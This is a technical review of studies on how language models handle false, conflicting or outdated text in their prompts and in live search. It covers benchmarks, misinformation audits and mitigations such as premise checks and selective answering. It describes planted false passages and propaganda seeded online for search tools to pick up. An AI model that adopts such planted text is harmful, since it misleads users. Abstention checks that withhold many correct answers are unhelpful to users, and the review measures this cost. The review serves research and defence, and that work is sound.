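In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how six models respond to wrong text in the prompt. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and compared each model's replies with its answers when given no document.

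| Model | Took the document's false answer over its own correct one | Took the document's correct answer over its own false one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but Opus accepted about half as many falsehoods. If accepted corrections count as hits and accepted falsehoods as false alarms, the signal-detection measure d′ is about 1.8 for Opus and 1.0 for GPT-4o. A model can therefore resist false text and still accept corrections.

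Small, believable errors are more dangerous than large ones, at least in that the model is more likely to accept them. Without the document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference document gave 30 mg. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg, which was also wrong.

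Models were less likely to prefer the document when they were more confident in their closed-book answer, by 1 to 4.5 points for every ten points of extra probability they gave that answer. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that ranks the model's confidence with and without the document and keeps the answer that ranks higher. Among cases where either GPT-4o or the document was right, the correction raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but errors from keeping a false closed-book answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

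Adding four related documents to the false one reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer, from 58.2% of cases to 38.3%. The extra text also lowered accuracy with a correct document, especially for Claude Opus, which fell from 93.9% to 84.3%. All of these models are now out of date, and the test had a far higher share of false documents than ordinary search, so the percentages do not predict how often a user would meet such an error.

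### Do stronger models resist?

Jeripity Venkata repeated the experiment on newer models in 2026, with 450 questions from Mallen and colleagues' set. Most were about films, books and other creative works. A program put one confident false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director. In a second version, the model answered the question in an earlier turn of the conversation, then saw the false sentence. A third version, run on 100 of the questions, added an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

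| Model | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after answering first | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These rates include many questions that the models could not answer correctly on their own, since closed-book accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 62.0%. But the strongest models usually adopted the false answer even when they knew the right one. In another version, where the prompt only quoted the model's closed-book answer back to it, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had got right, and Claude did so on 93.2% of 234.

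The setup may overstate how easily false documents mislead the models in practice. A statement followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, where the natural response is to repeat the statement. The large effect of the instruction to "use your own knowledge" supports this explanation, at least for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. However, every document in the experiment was false, so the experiment could not show whether the instruction also makes a model ignore a correct update. If a fact had changed after training, following the instruction would produce an outdated answer.

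Having the model answer first has a similar drawback, since it makes the model less likely to accept correct notes as well as wrong ones. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a wrong note without an explanation turned 27.6% of a model's correct answers on borderline questions into wrong ones, compared with 5.2% without advice. A false explanation raised the figure to 40.2%. When the prompt replayed the model's earlier reasoning and answer, the wrong note overturned only 1.9% of correct answers, but a correct note fixed just 23.3% of wrong answers, compared with 80.2% without the replay.

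An instruction to rely on memory also gave much less protection in Sun, Bai and Dredze's *Task Matters* (2025). The researchers first identified answers that a model gave consistently, then showed it passages that agreed or conflicted with them. If the model's answer was that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the explanation in a plausible conflicting passage might be Mars's gravity, and in an implausible one, a dance party. When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible conflicting passage and 33.7% with a plausible one.

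GPT-5.5 did far better with the same kind of instruction, but the model was not the only difference between the tests. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, which can make a stronger case than a single sentence, and multiple-choice questions that listed the passage's answer as an option. Their questions also had more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switched answers had failed to follow the instruction but had not necessarily said anything false.

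The fame of a subject still matters in newer models. When GPT-5.5 had answered first, it abandoned its answer for 94.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to update on changeable facts, and that a fact's changeability predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. This is a problem for search, because people most need new text for changeable facts. Jeripity Venkata found no separate effect from how often editors had revised a subject's entry in the Wikidata database, but the questions were mostly about facts that do not change, such as who directed a film.

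### GRAB-RAG: the same questions with good, missing and false passages

The tests above measure whether a model switches answers. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asks whether a model that may abstain will do so when a passage is false. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, takes 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and supplies five passages in four conditions:

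- Supportive: all five slots hold passages that support the answer, with repeats where the dataset has fewer than five.
- Degraded: three slots hold supporting passages and two hold related passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five passages are related but lack the answer.
- Misleading: one supporting passage has a false answer swapped in, and the other four lack the answer.

For example, one passage identifies Tami Lynn, born in 1942 in New Orleans, as the singer of a song. To make the misleading version, a program changed only the name, replacing it with "Anne Archer". It found a usable swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan checked 200 of the swaps by hand and judged 87% to be fluent or only slightly awkward. One of the broken swaps named the Samuel Adams Brewery as Indonesia's opponent. Leaving out the broken swaps made the models do slightly worse.

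The three models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All ran in compressed versions that fit on one consumer graphics card. Each model had to mark every reply as "answer" or "abstain" under five procedures. Three of the procedures used a single prompt, and the other two added a check for conflict. The figures are averages over the three models and two sets of questions.

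| Procedure | Answered with misleading passages | Answered with supportive passages | Good answers lost, supportive | Good answers lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Told to abstain if the text is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition | 8.7% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Compare with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
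| Check passages against the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

"Good answers" are those that the model gets right with supportive passages and the instruction to abstain, so that procedure loses none of them in the fourth column. Compared with the plain prompt, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

The instruction worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing, with no model answering more than 1% of those questions. When given one false passage, the same models answered 41.6% of questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were correct, and most of the rest were wrong in some other way. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

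With the instruction to abstain, models answered 43.1% to 74.3% of the misleading Natural Questions items but only 13.6% to 27.9% of those from HotpotQA, a gap that the average obscures. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question depends on, so the model detects that the passages do not fit together, even if it cannot identify the name as false.

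This result is only limited evidence against the models, because they were instructed to answer using only the supplied text, and a model that repeated the false name was following that instruction. Closed-book, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they usually lacked the knowledge to challenge the passage. GRAB-RAG also counts any answer to a misleading item as a failure, even a correct one. A person unfamiliar with Tami Lynn who could read only those five passages would probably fail too.

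### Why a sufficiency test passes a false passage

Joren and colleagues define sufficiency in terms of the question and the text alone. Whether the answer is true also depends on facts outside the prompt. If "Tami Lynn" is replaced with "Anne Archer", the passage is still sufficient, even though the replacement changes whether it is true.

GRAB-RAG instructed models to abstain if the text lacked enough information. The altered passage has enough information, so a model that follows the instruction correctly will answer, and reasoning longer about sufficiency should not change that. Catching the error requires comparing the passage with something else, such as the model's parametric knowledge or an independent source.

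Setiawan's two checks use parametric knowledge. Both begin by asking the model the question again without any passages. If it abstains or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the original answer stands. Otherwise, the first check measures the overlap in words between the two answers with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in one answer that also appear in the other, and recall is the same share with the two answers swapped. If F1 is below 0.8, the system abstains. The second check uses another model, trained to detect whether one text contradicts another. It compares every passage with the statement that the closed-book answer is correct, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts that statement.

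The word-overlap check and the contradiction check each cut answers to misleading items by about two thirds. But the word-overlap check also cut answers to supportive items by more than half, from 79.3% to 33.4%, so much of its effect came from withholding answers indiscriminately. A small model's closed-book answer is often wrong, and a wrong answer can conflict with a good passage as easily as with a bad one. The contradiction check was more selective, but it still discarded 31.0% of the good answers.

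Weak parametric knowledge can also leave a check without a closed-book answer to compare. Phi-4-mini abstained closed-book on 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the word-overlap check reduced the share of misleading items it answered only from 13.6% to 13.0%. If the model's closed-book answer matches the false passage, neither check will catch the error.

To test how much of the loss of good answers came from wrong closed-book answers, Setiawan gave the contradiction check the true answer instead, using Llama on Natural Questions. With supportive passages, the loss fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the rate of answers to misleading items barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. With degraded passages, the loss was still 58.3%, perhaps because the checker treats related passages without the answer as contradictions. A real system would not have the true answer, but the comparison suggests that a model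 with better knowledge would lose fewer good answers. Setiawan did not test larger models.

### When sources disagree

In GRAB-RAG, no other passage contradicted the false one, but Setiawan cites a finding by Liu and others that roughly a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient, so an instruction to abstain could work in such cases if the model detects the conflict.

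One conflicting document can outweigh the help from the others. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) starts with sets of documents that contain the answer and changes one document in each. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% when the changed document contradicted the rest. The percentages fit a test of 57 questions, in which case the model got seven fewer right. Adding a negation to a document often did less damage, probably because the document still contained the right name for the model to copy.

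Models sometimes answer from an outdated statement even when the prompt shows which statement is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), models received a current statement together with either an unrelated statement or an older one that it had replaced, and the prompt gave their order in time. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated statement but only 33 with the outdated one. Qwen3 fell from 74 to 65. All the wrong answers matched the outdated statement.

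The models may have relied on what they learned in training if many items resemble the one about *The Marriage of Figaro*. Its current statement names Thomas Kyd as the author, and its outdated one names Pierre Beaumarchais, who really did write the play. Real updates can also contradict what a model learned in training, though. For example, a model trained before Croatia adopted the euro in 2023 has learned that the country uses the kuna.

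Agreement among sources isn't a safe guide either. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that models favour evidence that fits what they learned in training. The same findings show that models favour the answer found in the most documents, so a mistake copied across ten websites would look like strong support for a wrong answer.

### Audits of assistants with live search

Unlike controlled tests, which use artificial errors, audits put questions to the assistants that people actually use. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the prompts come from NewsGuard's catalogue of provably false claims. People planted some of the false text online in the hope that search tools would pick it up.

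According to The Decoder, the ten chatbots in the audit repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero as companies added live search. If every other reply corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among replies that gave an answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near doubling across all replies. The companies also changed their models that year, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of search.

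NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. With only ten claims, a different selection could change the rate noticeably.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a joint test that compared chatbots with ordinary search. The test used 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them. Each story had one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered the questions in July 2026. A reply counted as a success only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

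The chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. They left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. This is a fair point about how often people meet these errors, but it doesn't address how the tools handle such questions.

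NPR also found signs that bad sources contributed to the failures. Claude's failed replies cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI wrote in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not rerun the questions without the bad sources or with search turned off, so these are associations.

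AI assistants also make errors on ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, including the BBC. Professional journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, but mostly because of poor sourcing, so that figure is not a rate of false statements. The results are more than a year old, and the audit did not separate mistakes in the sources from mistakes in reading them.

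Good sources do not help if the model follows a false detail in the question instead. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did well on questions about BBC news, but the researchers also tested versions that included one false detail and the option "insufficient information to answer". *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that Grok 4 scored 70% on these questions, at least 15 points more than any other model. GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% or so expected from random guessing among the six options.

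## Keeping the benefit while limiting the harm

Much of the harm from exemplars and snippets occurs on prompts that the model would have handled well without them. The four main ways to limit it are searching only when the model needs to, checking a question's premise against retrieved facts, withholding answers that are likely to be wrong, and balancing the exemplars. Each has its own drawback, which researchers have usually measured less carefully than the benefit.

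### Searching only for obscure subjects

Retrieval cost GPT-3 right answers mainly on well-known subjects, so Mallen and colleagues proposed adaptive retrieval, which fetches text only for questions that are likely to need it. Their version uses the number of times people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month:

1. Group practice questions by the relationship they ask about, such as a film's director or a person's occupation.
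2. For each relationship, find the page-view threshold that gives the highest accuracy.
3. For a new question, retrieve text if the subject's page views fall below the threshold. Otherwise, answer without it.

The best version combined retrieved paragraphs with background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote for itself. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. Always retrieving scored 41%, but either the closed-book or the retrieved answer was right for 51% of questions, so choosing between them correctly could have added up to 10 points.

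Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they stored so few facts that they needed retrieved text for nearly every question. On a second set of questions, mostly about obscure subjects, the threshold cut GPT-3's cost by 15% without lowering accuracy.

The rule can fail when a fact about a well-known subject has changed. For example, it might skip the search for Croatia's current currency because Croatia is a well-known country. The rule also needs a question with one identifiable subject, as all of the researchers' template questions had.

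### Searching when the model is unsure

In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) have the model answer a question without retrieved documents and report whether it is certain. The system retrieves a document and asks again only if the model reports being uncertain.

Models are too often certain. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 was certain and wrong on 36.7% of the questions. Ni and colleagues therefore told the models that they would be punished for being certain and wrong, and asked them to explain their answers. The table shows the results on 500 questions with a modern search program, whose top document contained the answer 61% of the time.

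| Model | Plain prompt, no search | Always search | New prompt, no search | New prompt, search if unsure | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 35.2% | 53.4% | 31.6% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 49.6% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 16.8% |
| ChatGPT | 46.8% | 50.6% | 53.6% | 55.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 69.8% | 65.0% | 67.6% | 33.2% |

ChatGPT searched on fewer than a quarter of the questions and scored five points higher than when it always searched. Most of that advantage came from the new prompt, since ChatGPT scored 53.6% with that prompt and no search. ChatGPT might also have scored higher with constant searching if the prompt had asked for an explanation, but the comparison doesn't include that.

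Searching only when the model is unsure protects against poor retrieval but lowers accuracy when retrieval is good. With an older search program whose top document contained the answer only 26% of the time, ChatGPT scored 22.8% when it always searched and 50.4% when it searched only if unsure. With documents known to contain the answer, it scored 80.0% when it always searched and 64.6% when it searched only if unsure, because it skipped the search on questions where it was confidently wrong.

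### Models that decide for themselves

Recent models usually have the option of calling a search tool. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about details in news articles from November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on at least 90% of the news questions but on only two of the 200 familiar ones. Access to search raised accuracy on the news questions from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok 4 Fast.

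Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it abstained without searching. Its prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok received the same instruction and searched anyway, while GPT-5 mini did not receive it because of a coding error.

The wording of the questions probably made it easier for the models to decide whether to search. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the familiar questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, mainly by adding a point for searching and answering correctly and subtracting one for failing to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a cue and about 0.58 on those without. A model could therefore still answer from memory when a question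 is about a recent change but doesn't sound recent, such as which currency Croatia uses.

Models also have to decide when to stop searching. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let nine models search up to ten times for each of 1,188 questions. Half were answerable. The rest were about things nobody knows, had false premises or left out necessary details. For these, the researchers counted either objecting to the question or admitting ignorance as a correct abstention.

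Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half of the questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, eight of the nine models abstained less often. The drop was small for most of them, but the abstention rate of Hermes3-3B, a small model, fell 33 points. The other eight models' rates fell about 2.5 points on average. In one case, Kimi-K2 replied without search that nobody has established the location of Atlantis. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

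Limiting the number of searches reduces this problem and saves money. When Xie and colleagues varied the limit for o4-mini, the share of correct replies across both halves was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with one, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled the cost per correct reply. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites another experiment in which accuracy stopped rising after about three searches. Three is a sensible starting limit, though questions with many steps may need more. *From Search to Decision* (2026) surveys a more flexible approach, which is to train models to decide after each result whether to continue, rephrase the query, verify something or stop.

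### Checking a premise against retrieved facts

A general warning applies to every question, including the sound ones. Qin and colleagues designed a system that warns the model only when a separate check has found a false premise. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini turns the question into a logical form, which states a relation between two things. For example, a question about whether the last *Lord of the Rings* film was nominated for best director becomes Nominated(film, award), with the names of that film and that award filled in.
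2. A search program looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things and the relation between them.
3. GPT-4o-mini reads the retrieved facts and the logical form and decides whether the premise is false.
4. If it is, the program adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." to the question. Otherwise, the question stays as it was. The main model then answers.

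The researchers compared the system with four simpler methods on yes-or-no questions about films, plays and other art.

| Model | Question alone | Premise verification | Retrieved facts, no verdict | General warning | Most common of three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.8% | 92.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
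| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 86.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.5% | 91.4% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Premise verification came first or tied for first with every model, but the test makes its advantage hard to judge. The dataset contains six false versions of each true question, and every score in the table is a multiple of 1/105, which suggests a sample of 90 false questions and 15 true ones. A program that always replied "No" would score 85.7% on such a sample, higher than GPT-4o-mini's score with the question alone. The questions are also yes-or-no, so a model can answer "No" without objecting to anything, which is easier than rebutting the false premise in "When did the UK adopt the euro?"

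How often the check wrongly flags valid questions depends heavily on their wording. With the best search program, the check caught 94.4% of false premises and wrongly flagged about 1% of the 15 valid questions, which probably means none. Without retrieved facts, GPT-4o-mini caught 44.4% of false premises and wrongly flagged 26.7% of valid questions. But when the researchers rewrote the questions to be longer and more natural, the same setup wrongly flagged eight of the 15 valid ones (53.3%).

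Qin and colleagues also break down how the final answers to valid questions changed, from a net loss of 14 correct answers for Mistral-7B to a net gain of 35 for GPT-4o-mini. The totals in this breakdown may be estimates scaled up from the small sample, because they equal the rounded percentage gains multiplied by 4,969, the size of the full dataset.

The system's results on CREAK are better evidence because about half of the claims in that set are true. The best setup caught 92.8% of the false claims, up from 72.5% without retrieved facts, and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the true ones, down from 10.3%. d′, which measures how well the system separates true claims from false ones, rose from about 1.9 to 2.8. On FEVER, the system caught 94.1% of false claims, up from 18.8% without retrieved facts, but it also wrongly flagged 16.3% of true ones, up from 1.5%. Retrieved facts made the system much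 better at telling true claims from false ones on both sets, but on FEVER they also made it more likely to flag claims in general.

One of the paper's examples shows how a false alarm could arise. The question asks whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards, and the system retrieved the fact that it received one at the 81st Academy Awards. The system correctly called the premise false, but a film can receive awards at both, so the fact doesn't contradict the premise. The system could wrongly reject a true premise in the same way if the database didn't include it.

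Adding more passages to the prompt does not reliably help a model accept true assumptions. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B assumptions from Syn-QA² to check. It accepted 22.7% of the true ones with no passages, 44.3% with the four most relevant passages, and 12.7% with every available passage. It rejected at least 95% of the false ones in all three cases.

### Answering selectively

With selective answering, the system either shows the model's reply unchanged or withholds it. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising the standard for showing an answer usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy.

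Joren and colleagues decide with a logistic model, a formula that turns several signals into a probability. One signal is s, which is 1 if a small rating model judges the retrieved text sufficient and 0 if not. The other is c, the main model's own estimate that its answer is correct. The predicted chance of a hallucination is

h = 1 / (1 + e^z), where z = b₀ + b₁c + b₂s

The weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from questions with known answers. The system withholds an answer if h is above a chosen threshold.

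The table works through six invented questions, using b₀ = −3, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1.5.

| Question | Confidence c | Sufficient text? | Predicted risk h | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | 9% | Right |
| B | 0.95 | No | 31% | Right |
| C | 0.90 | No | 35% | Wrong |
| D | 0.80 | Yes | 15% | Right |
| E | 0.60 | Yes | 29% | Right |
| F | 0.30 | Yes | 57% | Wrong |

Answering all six questions gives 100% coverage and a selective accuracy of 4/6, or 67%. Answering the four questions with the highest confidence (A, B, C and D) gives 67% coverage and 75% selective accuracy. Answering only when the text is sufficient (A, D, E and F) gives the same coverage and selective accuracy. With both signals and a threshold of 33%, the system answers A, B, D and E, and all four answers are right.

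Real gains are smaller. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency signal raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than 5% over using confidence alone when the system answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B, an open Google model, selective accuracy on the same dataset rose by over 10% when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. On Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly overall, the signal did not improve selective accuracy.

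The cost is the right answers that the system withholds. As a share of all questions, this is

accuracy at full coverage − coverage × selective accuracy

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right when it answers all of them, and that with selective answering it answers 70% of them and gets 75% of those right. Correct answers then fall from 60% to 52.5% of all questions, while wrong answers fall from 40% to 17.5%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use, and the threshold for answering can be adjusted to suit it. The two-pass conflict checks, by contrast, abstain whenever they find a disagreement.

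Under this method, a false passage can still count as sufficient, and Joren and colleagues left out FreshQA's false-premise questions. Setting the weights also requires known answers to similar questions, and the weights may stop working when the model changes.

### Exemplars to accept, rebut and abstain on

Varshney and colleagues' balanced examples showed LLaMA-2 when to accept a statement and when to rebut it, but not when to abstain. A fuller set would include all three kinds of reply, preferably on one subject so that the model cannot infer from the topic which kind to give.

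| Reply | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | When did Croatia adopt the euro? | January 2023. |
| Rebut | When did Denmark adopt the euro? | Denmark has not adopted the euro. It uses the krone. |
| Abstain | Which shop in Zagreb took the first payment in euros? | I don't know. |

Xie and colleagues ran the closest published test. They compared the plain prompt, an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the same instruction followed by five examples. Two of the examples have ordinary answers, such as Paris for the capital of France. The other three ask who will be president of the United States in 2050, what the capital of the moon is, and, without naming a place, what the weather is like. Their answers give a short reason and end in "I don't know."

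| Prompt | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| With the instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| With the instruction and exemplars | 69.6% | 63.4% |

These are averages over six models, all with search. Most of the gain came from the instruction. The exemplars raised the average score on unanswerable questions by 3.2 points and lowered it by 0.3 on answerable ones, but their effect varied greatly between models. They raised GPT-4o-mini's score on unanswerable questions by 13.9 points and lowered Qwen3-235B's by 8.9. By the break-even calculation, the instruction and exemplars together improve overall accuracy if more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable.

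This result is encouraging, but it does not fully test a three-way set, with separate exemplars for accepting, rebutting and abstaining. The question about the capital of the moon calls for a rebuttal, but the exemplar's final answer is still "I don't know", so the set teaches the model to treat a false premise and a missing fact alike. The scoring doesn't separate them either. The three unanswerable exemplars also match the three kinds of unanswerable question in the test, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds. No study yet seems to have used a three-way set and scored all three kinds of reply.

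The best mix of answerable and unanswerable examples is also unknown. Earlier turns in a conversation can act like examples, and Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini abstained less on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. *Omni-Persona* (2026) reports that a small share of unanswerable examples worked better than an even split in training, but this may not hold for prompts.

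### What each design costs

Model providers usually charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output, and search services charge by the query. Xie and colleagues cite prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, and $5 per thousand searches. They count one search as 500 output tokens in their cost measure, but at these prices a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so the measure understates the cost of searching.

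The estimates below use the same prices and these assumptions:

- The question and instruction take 50 tokens, and an ordinary answer takes 100.
- The prompt with exemplars and snippets has five exemplars of 400 tokens each, including their own short search results, and ten snippets of 80 tokens.
- In Lazaridou and colleagues' design, each prompt contains 15 exemplars and one paragraph and takes 2,000 tokens, just under Gopher's limit. One call produces four answers of ten tokens each.
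- Scoring those 200 answers takes 450 more calls of the same length. Two of the probabilities need a call for every answer, and a third needs one for every paragraph.

| Design | Model calls | Searches | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 | $0.07 |
| Exemplars and snippets | 1 | 1 | 2,850 | 100 | $5.49 |
| 50 paragraphs, without the extra scoring | 50 | 1 | 100,000 | 2,000 | $21.20 |
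| 50 paragraphs, with the extra scoring | 500 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | $156.20 |

The full 50-paragraph design uses about 350 times as many input tokens as the prompt with exemplars and snippets and costs about 28 times as much. The cost estimate for scoring is probably too high, because Lazaridou and colleagues used a much smaller model for it and many of the 200 answers would be duplicates. Many providers also charge less for text repeated across prompts, such as the exemplars. But the table leaves out the cost of downloading 20 web pages per question.

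Answering a thousand questions with exemplars and snippets costs $5.49, of which $5 is for search. Removing all five exemplars would save only 30 cents, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out. Searching less often would save much more: if a model first answered every question closed-book and then searched for 30% of them, the total would be about $1.71.

Premise verification adds two short model calls and a database lookup, which cost little at these prices. The cost of selective answering depends on how the system measures confidence. The cheap way is to ask the model for its two most likely answers and their probabilities in one call. For open models, Joren and colleagues instead sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether its answer was correct. With the snippet prompt, those 25 calls would add about $11 in input tokens per thousand questions.

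### Testing a change before using it

The same control can help one model and harm another, so anyone adding a control should test it on the model they will use and the kind of questions they expect. The test needs false-premise, correct-premise and unanswerable prompts, with a separate score for each type.

1. **Collect matched questions.** Use the same subjects and similar wording for all three kinds. Xie and colleagues paired each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar meaning and length. Include correct-premise questions that the model already answers well, since these show the harm most clearly.
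2. **Check the labels.** Make sure that neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answers to the unanswerable questions, and check again before each test. Xie and colleagues dropped a question about when a television character died, because the character was alive when its writers labeled it unanswerable and later died in the show.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** Run the old and new prompts on the same questions. Save the search results and reuse them, unless the change affects the search itself.
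4. **Grade the type of reply.** On false premises, count rebuttals and acceptances. On correct premises, count right answers, wrong answers, wrongful rejections and abstentions. On unanswerable questions, count abstentions, premise denials and inventions. If a model does the grading, check a sample by hand. Xie and colleagues' grader agreed with a person on 84 of 100 replies, and in ten of the other 16 it saw an abstention where the person did not.
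5. **Count the replies that changed.** For each kind of question, record how many replies the new prompt fixed and how many it broke. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that a two-way split into answerable and unanswerable ignores questions that have an answer beyond the model's reach. Comparing replies deals with this. An abstention that replaces a wrong answer is an improvement, and one that replaces a right answer is a loss.
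6. **Weight the results by expected use.** Multiply the change for each kind of question by how common that kind is, and add the three results. If some errors do more harm than others, give them more weight.

These invented results come from a test with 200 questions of each kind.

| Questions | Share of expected use | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 10% | 60% | 80% | 44 | 4 |
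| Correct premise | 80% | 90% | 87% | 4 | 10 |
| Unanswerable | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30 | 10 |

The weighted change is 0.1 × 20 − 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 10, a gain of 0.6 points. To see whether a change could be due to chance, divide the difference between the fixed and broken replies by the square root of their sum:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)

A z value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. It is 5.8 for false premises and 3.2 for unanswerable questions, but only −1.6 for correct premises, so the size of the loss on correct-premise questions is uncertain. If the true loss were four points instead of three, the new prompt would lower overall accuracy. Correct-premise questions have the most weight in the total, so the test should include more of them than of either other kind.
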